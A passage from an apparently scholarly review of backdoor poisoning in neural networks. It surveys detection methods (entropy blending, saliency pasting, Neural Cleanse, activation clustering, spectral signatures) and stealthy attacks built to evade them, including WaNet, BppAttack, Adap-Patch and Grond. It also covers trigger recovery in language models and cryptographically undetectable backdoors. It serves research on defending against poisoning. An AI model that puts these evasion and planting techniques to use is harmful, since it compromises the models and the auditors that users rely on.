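At a 1% false alarm rate, the method missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in four of five tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In the fifth, with a small square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough and added about six milliseconds per image. The method also narrowly separated clean CIFAR-10 images from ones with a faint Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole picture. The lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.0035 and the highest for a triggered one was 0.0024, so the separation might not hold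 for new images.

The method depends on a trigger that works whatever else is in the image. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor that was meant to work on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Its success rate was 98.2% on those seven, but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. Triggered and clean images still differed in entropy overall, but a tester would need examples of triggered images to use the difference. Gao and colleagues therefore treat such triggers as outside the method's scope.

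### Saliency maps and pasted regions

Another test takes the most influential part of a suspect image and pastes it onto clean images. To find that part, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, use a saliency map, a heatmap of the areas that contribute most to a prediction. A late layer of an image classifier contains many feature maps, which are coarse grids showing where in the image the network has detected something. If Aₖ is one of these maps and s the score of the predicted class, the heatmap is

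M = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ), where αₖ is the average of ∂s/∂Aₖ over the grid

Suppose one map responds to wings and has an α of 0.2, while another responds to the attacker's square and has an α of 2. If both activate equally strongly, the second adds ten times as much to the heatmap, so the heatmap is brightest at the square.

Chou and colleagues keep the area where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum, and also try versions without the parts that matter for other likely classes. They paste each resulting region onto 100 clean images and count how many the network now assigns to the suspect image's class. A large region could change predictions just by covering the original object, so they also paste random noise of the same shape, which doesn't change the predictions as a trigger does.

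On a face recognition network, the method detected 365 of 368 successful attacks and had a false alarm rate of about 0.3%. However, the attacker had planted that backdoor by changing the network's weights. The test on a network with poisoned training data used Gu and colleagues' traffic sign detector with the flower sticker. The method detected 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs (13%). Chou and colleagues think this network's heatmaps, which had a grid of only 12 by 12, were too coarse, so the pasted regions probably included unrelated parts of the sign.

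This test works only if the trigger occupies one small area that can be cut out, which rules out triggers such as a cartoon blended over the whole photograph or a slight warping of the image.

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, detect triggers without the heatmap. Their tester sees only the network's output labels and has at most 30 clean images. The method pastes the center of the suspect image, in 16 sizes, onto clean images, and also pastes the centers of clean images onto the suspect image. The second swap helps detect a trigger square in the corner, because it covers the real object but leaves the square in place. If the prediction stays the same, something outside the center determines it. Four of the method's five measures compare labels after such swaps, and Fu and colleagues expect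 these four to do badly on whole-image triggers. The fifth adds random noise to the suspect image and records how often the prediction stays the same.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, needs no triggered input. For every class b, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign all clean images to b. A mask m determines how much of each pixel the pattern p replaces, so the altered image is (1 − m)·x + m·p. In outline, the search is

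minimize over m and p: Σ L(F((1 − m)·x + m·p), b) + λ‖m‖₁, summed over clean images x

The first term is low when the network classifies the altered images as b, and the second keeps the mask small. For most classes, the pattern has to replace much of the image, but for the attacker's class, the original square or something like it is enough. The tester needs some clean images and the network's weights, which are required to compute gradients.

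The method then compares the mask sizes, using the distance from the median:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

Suppose the ten CIFAR-10 masks cover 9, 58, 62, 66, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84 and 90 pixels, and the smallest is for "bird". The median is 72, and the median distance from it is 9. Multiplying that distance by the standard factor of 1.4826 gives 13.3, so the index for "bird" is 63/13.3, or 4.7. No other class exceeds 1.4. Nguyen and Tran (2020) explain in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* that the method treats an unusually small pattern with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

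The comparison works only if most classes are clean. If the attacker plants a separate trigger for each of six classes, the median will be small and the backdoored classes will no longer stand out. Gao and colleagues infer from the published results that Neural Cleanse stops working when more than about 37% of classes have their own triggers. They also note that large triggers reportedly evade it.

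To be found this way, a trigger has to work on every image as well as be small. Nguyen and Tran instead used a generator that makes a different trigger for each image. On CIFAR-10, its triggers succeeded 99.3% of the time. When they put a trigger made for one image on another, the network still classified 88.2% of the images correctly. No single small pattern activates this backdoor, and Neural Cleanse did not detect it. But the attacker trained the network together with the generator, so someone who can only alter data can't use this attack.

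Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, move the search from pixels to feature space. For each class k, they look for the smallest vector s that makes the last layer choose k when s is added to the feature vector of any clean image:

minimize ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(φ(x) + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image x

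Here wₖ contains the last layer's weights for class k. Suppose there are only two classes, wₖ − wⱼ is (3, 4), and the clean image furthest from class k has a margin of −10. The shortest vector that raises this margin to 0 is (1.2, 1.6), which has a length of 2. A margin of −30 would require a length of 6.

The poisoned class stands out because its vector is unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues explain that training on poison moves the boundary of the attacker's class toward the clean images. The search for this vector has a single best solution that standard software can find, whereas the search over pixels can get stuck on a poor pattern. The method works regardless of how many pixels the trigger changes, as long as the resulting shift in feature space is small and similar for all images. It yields a shift in activations and the name of a class, but not a picture of the trigger. To remove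 the backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues retrain the network to give the correct label even after this shift.

A trigger pattern recovered from a network need not match the attacker's. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) made substitute triggers that worked, without using the original trigger or any training data. They first put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and combined the classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of each image. Tiny changes no longer fool such a classifier, so any change that still fools it is large enough for a person to interpret.

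Sun and colleagues poisoned a classifier of pandas and airplanes so that it labeled images containing the trigger "airplane". When they altered panda images to fool the modified classifier, patches of color appeared that mostly resembled the trigger's colors. A person then cut out such a patch, or made a square in the same color, and used it as a new trigger. Some substitutes worked better than the original. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers, so ordinary adversarial patches do not explain the result. Sun and colleagues conclude that anyone who can analyze a poisoned classifier can attack it. They tested only patches, and other kinds of trigger would need a different way of making substitutes.

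### Separate groups in feature space

An auditor who has the training data can look for the poisoned images themselves. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) do this in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every image. They then sort the activations by label, reduce each vector to ten numbers, and divide each class into two groups with k-means clustering. This should separate the poisoned images from the clean ones, because the network classifies a real bird by its bird features but a truck with a square, labelled as a bird, by the square. The truck's activations also still reflect its truck features.

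K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the auditor needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three:

- **Size.** Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas poison forms a small group.
- **Silhouette score.** For each image, let d₁ be the average distance to its own group and d₂ that to the other group. The score is the average of (d₂ − d₁)/max(d₁, d₂), and a high value means that the groups are well separated.
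- **Retraining.** The auditor trains a new network without the suspect group and uses it to classify that group. Without the poison, the network should recognize a truck with a square as a truck.

Retraining was the most reliable method. The auditor divides the number of images that the new network assigns to their given label by the number it assigns to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. A class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

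With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels managed only 58.6%, so the network had made the difference between poisoned and clean images much clearer. The method also found all the poison among traffic signs. But these tests used much larger shares of poison than Yang and colleagues' attack, whose 20 images would make up only 0.4% of the bird class. With so few, k-means could easily split the real birds into two groups instead of separating out the poison.

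Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, show how much the dose matters. They also take the feature vectors for one label, but look for the direction v in which the vectors vary most. Each image gets an outlier score,

τ = ((φ(x) − μ)·v)²

where μ is the average vector of the class. The auditor estimates the largest number of poisoned images there could be, deletes one and a half times as many images with the highest scores, and trains a new network.

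To see why v tends to point toward the poison, let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned vector. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If ε is 0.1, the distance is 10 and the clean vectors have a variance of 1, the poison adds 9, so this direction has about ten times the variance of any other. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups, apart from a small share of each, if

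‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the largest variance within either group. With 10% poison, the averages have to be 7.7σ apart. With 0.4%, they have to be 39σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at smaller distances.

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabeled images with a small mark, such as a single colored pixel. Their main results also support the link between an attack's success rate and how easily a tester can detect it. In all eight settings where the success rate exceeded 95%, the method removed every poisoned image. It missed the most poisoned images, 57 of 250, in the weakest attack, which had a success rate of 74.2%. After retraining, that rate fell to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

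Both methods require poisoned images to form a distinct group in feature space. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that subtle triggers may not create one, and gives a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as an example. In clean-label poisoning, a bird with a trigger is still labelled "bird", so it has no truck features to set it apart from the other birds.

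### Images that the network learns first

The loss should also fall sooner on poisoned images than on ordinary bird images, because every poisoned image increases the trigger weight v, while ordinary birds differ in pose, color and background.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this for nine attacks, each with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. For six of them, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. The loss fell faster for stronger attacks, and somewhat more slowly for two attacks that work through feature space, including feature collision.

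Simply removing images with a low loss does not work well, because the network soon learns many clean images too. Li and colleagues therefore change the training loss for the first 20 passes:

sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ, with γ = 0.5

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss on one image. Training lowers ℓ as usual when it is above 0.5, but below 0.5 the sign changes and training raises it. This keeps the loss on clean images near 0.5, while the loss on many poisoned images falls so quickly that it gets well below 0.5. The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the remaining 80 passes, training raises the loss on those images and lowers it on all the others, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.

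On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of ten attacks fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy was about one percentage point higher than without the defense. But isolating 1% of the images is easier when 10% are poisoned. If only 150 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, at least 350 of the 500 set aside would be clean.

The method relies on the trigger being easier to learn than the real content of the images. It was less effective against patterns blended over the whole image, which still succeeded 16.2% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that these patterns are harder to isolate because clean photographs can contain similar ones. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did worse, finding a high share of the poison for two of six attacks but performing poorly on the other four, whose triggers are complex and cover the whole image.

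### Recovering triggers from language models

Triggers are harder to find in text than in images. A program can change a pixel value slightly and follow the gradient, but it cannot change one word into another gradually. Trying every possibility is impractical for all but the shortest triggers, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three tokens.

The tester also has to know what to look for. Neural Cleanse can go through an image classifier's classes one by one because the list is fixed. A language model with a backdoor might write gibberish, switch to German or issue a malicious command. A tester who suspected an attack like the one by Souly and colleagues could try candidate strings and check whether perplexity rises, but this would not reveal a backdoor that makes the model write fluent German.

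Finding the trigger is much easier for someone who has the training data and knows that the model only sorts texts into classes. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues poisoned a classifier of movie reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labeling them negative. Activation clustering divided the reviews labeled negative into groups of 4,798 and 479. A standard program for finding the main topics of a text then listed the signature first in both topics of the smaller group. Words such as "good" and "fun" also appeared there, which is odd for negative reviews. An auditor could therefore read the trigger from the list without searching for it, but a common phrase would stand out less than this made-up word.

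The spectral calculation also works on data other than images, since it needs only feature vectors. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code. All the attacks in that paper had a success rate of 100%, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. For text inputs at test time, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of blending images. Most replacements would leave a short trigger intact, so the prediction should stay the same. They did not test this, and it would help only if changing a few words in a clean input normally changes the model's prediction.

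### A planted trigger or a strong natural feature?

Even if every step of the argument holds, a detector finds only a pattern with a strong and consistent effect. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that such patterns can also occur without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph is often enough to make a classifier label it "tennis ball". Earlier research found that antlers similarly make a network trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to label an image "deer". The birthday cake that Huang and colleagues found in CC3M may be another example.

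An attacker can also use a natural feature on purpose. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained network more likely to classify them as cats. A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible, and its label is correct, so a single image can't prove that someone planted it.

They conclude that finding backdoors is impossible without some assumption about the data or the attack. All the detectors described above make one. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, while activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poison separates from clean data in feature space. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows how detection can go wrong, describing trigger patterns that work on networks nobody has poisoned. Activation clustering gave overlapping silhouette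 scores for sets with and without such triggers, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average margin for the given label on images with a certain feature, when k other images with that feature are in the training set. The strength of the feature is

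g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of adding one more such image. If the average margin rises from 1.0 to 1.2 when the number of images with a square grows from 100 to 101, the strength of the square is 0.2. The justification is that a successful trigger must raise g from a low value to a high one, so g has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a trigger without poisoning anything.

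To measure strength without knowing the feature, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10. They used these networks to estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for each of the others. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support each other's labels and deleted the 10% of images that appeared in such groups most often.

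The following results, from four of the eight tests, show the share of triggered test images that the retrained network classified correctly. A value near 86% means the backdoor is gone.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defense | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 83.7% |
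| Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

Activation clustering was ineffective against the dirty-label attacks, the kind it was designed for. It had previously worked on handwritten digits, five types of traffic sign and movie reviews, but it may not work as well on more varied images. The high poisoning rates may also have hurt the outlier methods. If the attacker takes images from all classes at random, a rate of 5% means that about a third of the images with the target label are poisoned, so they are hardly outliers.

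The new assumption can fail too. In one test, 5% of the images were poisoned and each network was trained on half of the data. That half contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. The measured strength of the trigger was close to zero, and the estimates ranked poisoned images above clean ones only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training each network on 30% of the data instead raised this to 99%. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by looking at images they knew to be poisoned, whereas a real auditor would have to try several fractions without knowing which one worked. An older method, which also judges images by their effect on the network, did about as well as theirs in seven of the eight tests.

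How much the objection matters depends on the tester's purpose. A tester deciding whether to use a network can treat a strong tennis-ball effect as a defect, whatever caused it. Claiming that a dataset has been tampered with requires other evidence, such as identical pixels in unrelated photographs, labels that do not fit, or files that no longer match their stored fingerprints.

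## What it costs to hide a trigger

An attacker can make poison harder to find by altering fewer images or using a fainter trigger, but both weaken the backdoor. In the simplified classifier, let z now be the trigger's strength rather than just its presence. Each poisoned image raises the weight v by an amount proportional to z, and at test time the trigger adds v·z to the bird score. With n poisoned images, the trigger's total effect is roughly proportional to n·z², so an attacker who halves the strength needs about four times as many images for the same effect.

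### Fewer images or a fainter trigger

That classifier has a fixed detector for the trigger and learns only how much weight to give it. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, ask what changes when the network also learns its features. Their data form two classes, each a normally distributed cloud of points. The attacker takes a share π of one class (the source class), moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The victim then fits the model

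f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and predicts the class from the sign of f. The squared term is the one feature the model can learn. It responds to how far an input lies along the direction u, whichever side it is on. Without this term, the model resembles a victim that trains only the last layer of a frozen network. With it, u can line up with the trigger and the model acquires a trigger detector.

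In the model without the squared term, the trigger's effect is proportional to πα², as in the simplified classifier. In the other model, training sets β in proportion to πα², and the detector multiplies this by the square of the trigger's strength, so the effect is proportional to πα⁴. To keep the effect constant as π shrinks, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2) with fixed features, but only π^(−1/4) with learned ones. The required strengths are

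α(fixed) = (1/T) · (2κ / ((1 − κ)π))^(1/2)

α(learned) = (1/T) · (4κ / ((1 − κ)π))^(1/4)

where κ = S(S + Φ⁻¹(a)) / (1 + 2S²)

Here a is the success rate the attacker wants, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S measures how well separated the classes are, and clean accuracy is Φ(S). T expresses the trigger's strength in units of the natural variation within a class.

If S = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93.3%. With T = 1 and a target of 90%, κ = 1.5 × 2.78 / 5.5 = 0.759, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With 1% poison, the required strength is √(6.29/0.01), about 25, for fixed features and (12.57/0.01)^(1/4), about 6, for learned features.

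| Share of the source class poisoned | Strength needed, fixed features | Strength needed, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

Using a hundredth of the poison therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong in one case and about three times as strong in the other. An auditor who uses a linear model to estimate the danger would overestimate how conspicuous the trigger has to be. Clean accuracy does not help the auditor either, because it falls only by an amount of order π².

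The two formulas are exact only as the share of poison approaches zero. For a share of 1%, Seddik and Seddik's full expression gives a success rate of about 80% at a strength of 6, and reaching 90% requires a strength of almost 8. At a share of 0.01%, the formulas' error is small. The share is a fraction of the source class, so with two equal classes, 1% of the source class is 0.5% of the training set.

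Their formula implies that T is small when the trigger lies along a direction in which the data already vary a lot. If the variance in that direction is 100 instead of 1, T falls from 1 to 0.1, so an attacker who hides the trigger in this natural variation needs ten times the strength. They mistakenly write that T is large in this case and that the attack needs little strength.

### What the model leaves out

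Real images do not form two normally distributed clouds, and a deep network has more than one adjustable feature. The formulas also assume unlimited training data, a trigger that shifts every poisoned point by the same amount, and a direction u that matches the trigger as well as possible. Seddik and Seddik tested the last assumption by letting gradient descent choose u, with 10% poison. The overlap between u and the trigger, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.95 at a strength of 4 and 0.64 at 16. Their theory suggests that even a poor match is enough, since the learned detector dominates once the overlap exceeds about π^(1/4), which is 0.32 for 1% poison and 0.1 for 0.01%.

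They present the result as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found in language models, but it can explain only part of that finding. With 20 times as much clean data and the same number of poisoned examples, π falls by a factor of 20. The formula then requires a trigger about twice as strong, but a fixed word like SUDO has no obvious strength to increase.

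To test the formulas, Seddik and Seddik used three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the average and variation of the images in each class, drew 10,000 artificial points from normal distributions with the same properties, and poisoned between 1% and 36% of the source class. The trigger strengths needed closely followed the predicted exponents. This shows that the algebra works for realistic averages and variances, but the points were not images, and the experiments did not test poisoning rates below 1%.

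They also trained a neural network on the same pairs of classes, once with nearly frozen features and once with learned ones. The network with learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate. This is better evidence for deep networks, although it does not establish the exponent of −1/4. In their table of success rates, the model with fixed features is also less accurate on clean data (85% against 97% on the digits). The theory predicts equal clean accuracy, so the two models differ in more than their response to the trigger.

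### Bending the image or rounding its colors

One way to hide a trigger from people is to bend the image instead of adding anything to it, as Nguyen and Tran do in WaNet. They lay a 4 by 4 grid of control points over the image, shift each point by a small random amount, and interpolate a smooth displacement for every pixel in between. They use the same displacements as the trigger for every image.

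A network trained in the usual way on warped images learned small pixel-level traces of the warping rather than the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran therefore gave 10% of the training images the warp and the attacker's label, and another 20% a randomly disturbed version of the warp and the correct label, so that the network had to learn the exact warp. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, accuracy on clean images was 94.2%, and Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor. With a much weaker warp, the attack succeeded less often because the network treated the poisoned images as clean ones with wrong labels.

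In WaNet, the attacker fully controls training, so the original attack is not black-box poisoning. Someone who supplies only data could imitate it, because both of its steps change only images and labels. But they would have to alter 30% of the images, and they could not draw new random warps during training, which the original method does.

*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of colors in an image. If each color channel has only 32 possible values instead of 256, the values are about 8 apart, so rounding changes a pixel by about 4 at most in each channel. Dithering spreads the rounding errors over neighboring pixels so that smooth areas do not break up into visible bands. Because the network has trouble learning such a small change, the attack adds contrastive training with adversarially altered images, which teaches the network to respond to this particular rounding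 and not to similar changes. This step also requires control of training.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested BppAttack's faint trigger with less poison. On Tiny-ImageNet, lowering the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% cut BppAttack's success rate from 98.4% to 4.7%, while the success rate of the ordinary BadNets patch fell only from 100% to 94.0%. This fits the idea that a faint trigger needs more poison. BppAttack's success rate fell further even though its attacker had the advantage of controlling training.

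### Hiding from tests of the network

A trigger that people cannot see may still stand out inside the network. The input-aware attack by Nguyen and Tran avoids a single pattern by generating a trigger g(x) for each image x. Left to itself, the generator would settle on one pattern for all images, so its training loss includes the term

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

which is large when two different images get similar triggers. In addition, a tenth of the training images carry a trigger made for some other image and keep their correct labels, so that the network learns to ignore mismatched triggers. It does not ignore them completely, since accuracy on such images was about six percentage points below clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Like WaNet, the attack requires control of training, and the attacker has to run the generator on each input at test time.

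*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, designed to evade detectors such as activation clustering. Both need only altered data. The attacker leaves the correct labels on some of the triggered images, varies the trigger from image to image, and uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time.

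The simplified classifier shows how a weak association between trigger and label in training can become a strong one at test time. Suppose that trucks have a bird score of −4 and that the weak trigger has strength 1. Half of the triggered trucks are labeled "bird" and half "truck". Because the network cannot tell the two halves apart, the loss is lowest when it gives each image a bird probability of 0.5, which means a score of 0 and a trigger weight of 4. These images lie on the boundary between the classes instead of forming a group of their own. When the attacker doubles the trigger's strength at test time, the score becomes −4 + 2 × 4 = 4 and the probability of "bird" rises to 98%.

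A deep network may not extrapolate so neatly, and in practice the attacks are erratic. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch succeeded 92.2% of the time with 0.3% poison but only 30.1% with 5%. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded 3.0% of the time with 0.3% poison and 66.7% with 5%. The trigger is also more visible at test time. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared error of Adap-Patch's trigger was about ten times higher then than in the poisoned training images, so a paper that reports only the training images understates how visible the trigger is.

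Grond, the attack introduced in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is designed to leave little trace in the weights. Each channel in a convolutional network responds to some kind of pattern, and a backdoor often relies heavily on a few channels. A defender can therefore look for unusually sensitive channels and remove them. To make this harder, the attacker first computes a faint universal adversarial pattern on a surrogate model and uses it as the trigger on correctly labeled images. As with Narcissus, the trigger already resembles the target class, so the victim model has less to learn. During training, the attacker repeatedly suppresses the most sensitive channels, which spreads the backdoor over many others. An attacker who does not control training could still use the trigger, since the surrogate need not have the victim's architecture,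 but could not suppress the channels.

### Ten attacks measured in three places

Each of these methods reduces a particular footprint, meaning a measurable difference that the backdoor leaves in the input, in feature space or in the weights. Tajalli and colleagues tested whether attacks with a small footprint in one of these places also have small footprints in the others. They used ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette (a set of ten ImageNet classes), always with a ResNet18 as the victim model. They ran nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates on each dataset. The tenth, DFBA, edits a trained network and needs no poisoned data, so they ran it once per dataset, for 76 configurations in total.

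For the input, they used ten measures of the difference between an image and its triggered version, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. In feature space, they measured how far poisoned images lie from clean ones. One measure they introduce compares the clean images of the target class with the poisoned images from each original class:

(spread of the clean group + spread of the poisoned group) / distance between their centers

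With spreads of 2 and 3 and a distance of 10, the result is (2 + 3) / 10 = 0.5. If the distance shrinks to 2, the result rises to 2.5 and the groups overlap. The silhouette score can be misleading when the poisoned images form several small groups, and comparing one original class at a time avoids this. The weight analysis uses three estimates for each channel: how strongly it can amplify a signal, how much its activations change when the trigger appears, and a combination of the two.

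The following values are average percentile ranks within each dataset, from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest. DFST applies a style filter to the image.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Input | Feature space | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended image | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
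| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | The trained model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the input, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in the weights, so no attack has the smallest in all three. Xu and Picek, who helped invent Grond, also worked on the comparison, though the weight measures that favor Grond include older ones.

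The first five rows matter most for judging black-box poisoning. Their order by input footprint, from BadNets to Narcissus, is exactly the reverse of their order by weight footprint. No data-only attack in this comparison had a small footprint in both, though five attacks are too few to establish a general rule. BadNets has the smallest input footprint of the five, even though anyone can see its patch, because most of the measures, like PSNR, average over the whole image.

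Tajalli and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between the measures over all 76 configurations. A correlation of 1 means the configurations rank in the same order on both measures, and −1 means they rank in the opposite order. They resampled whole attacks to obtain the intervals, because configurations of the same attack are not independent.

| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
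|---|---|---|
| Within the input | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Within feature space | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Within the weights | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input and feature space | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input and weights | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature space and weights | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

A small input footprint therefore doesn't imply a small footprint inside the network. There is weaker evidence that hiding the trigger in the input makes the other footprints larger, because both intervals include zero. Part of the negative correlation with the weights may also come from the combined measure, which divides the backdoored network's reaction to the trigger by a clean network's reaction. A large change to the image increases the divisor.

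The weight measures also rank attacks differently. DFBA runs its backdoor through a single channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, it scored 413 on the measure of how much activations change, while no other attack exceeded 15. But it scored lower than BadNets on the combined measure, which averages over all the channels of the last convolutional layer. In repeated training runs, two of the three weight measures typically varied by about 17%, so a small difference between two single runs means little.

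### Small footprints of failed attacks

A backdoor is hard to detect if the network never learned it. On Imagenette, lowering BppAttack's poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% reduced the change in activations from 59.2 to 0.4, but the success rate also fell to 1.0%. The success rate was below 60% in 15 of the 76 configurations and below 80% in 25. Adap-Patch, which ranked first in feature space, reached 60% in only two of its eight configurations.

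When Tajalli and colleagues excluded the failures, the same attacks won in each place, but only one configuration each of Adap-Patch and Grond met the 80% threshold. They therefore retrained both attacks 14 more times on CIFAR-10. All 15 Grond models and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models reached 80%. In every run, each attack beat all 28 comparison models on two of the three measures for its own specialty. So the small footprints are real on CIFAR-10, but we can't tell from these runs whether they persist on the datasets where the attacks mostly failed.

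Across all the configurations, the attacks with the smallest input footprints, BppAttack and DFBA, had almost no loss in success rate, but they need more than access to data. In feature space and in the weights, the smallest footprints went with lower success rates. Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet had the smallest footprint in feature space and succeeded only 41.6% of the time.

Results also depended on the victim model's architecture. The ranking in feature space was similar on VGG16, another convolutional network, but much less similar on a small vision transformer, where WaNet's success rate fell to 22.1% and BppAttack's to 3.5%. Two of the three weight measures are defined only for convolutional channels, and Tajalli and colleagues did not measure weights on the transformer.

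They recommend that a paper on a hidden backdoor report:

- the threat model, the poisoning rate, the clean accuracy and the success rate next to every footprint;
- the place in which the authors claim the backdoor is hidden, and at least one measure from each of the three places if they claim that it is hidden in general;
- for the input, both a pixel-level and a perceptual measure, and whether they apply to the training or the test trigger;
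- for feature space, a measure of overall separation, plus one for each original class if the poisoned images may form several groups;
- for the weights, both the reaction to the trigger and the influence of the affected channels on the output.

Tajalli and colleagues advise against a single overall score, because attackers could optimize for it and because disagreement between measures often reveals where the backdoor left its footprint. Evading a particular detector is also weak evidence that a backdoor is well hidden. When they compared the footprints with the results of ten defenses, they found that each defense mostly exploited the kind of footprint it was designed for.

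### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

These measurements only cover known tests, and a new test might find what the old ones miss. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, rules this out for certain backdoors. In their definition, the attacker produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

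"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker to an existing classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier. In the paper's example of a bank's loan classifier, the attacker could hide the signature in the least significant digits of a loan application. Someone who can only query the model has no practical chance of finding an input that triggers the override. Even someone with the weights cannot produce such an input without the key, but they might notice that the network contains a signature checker.

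The other construction withstands inspection of the weights. It applies to a network with one hidden layer that computes

cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

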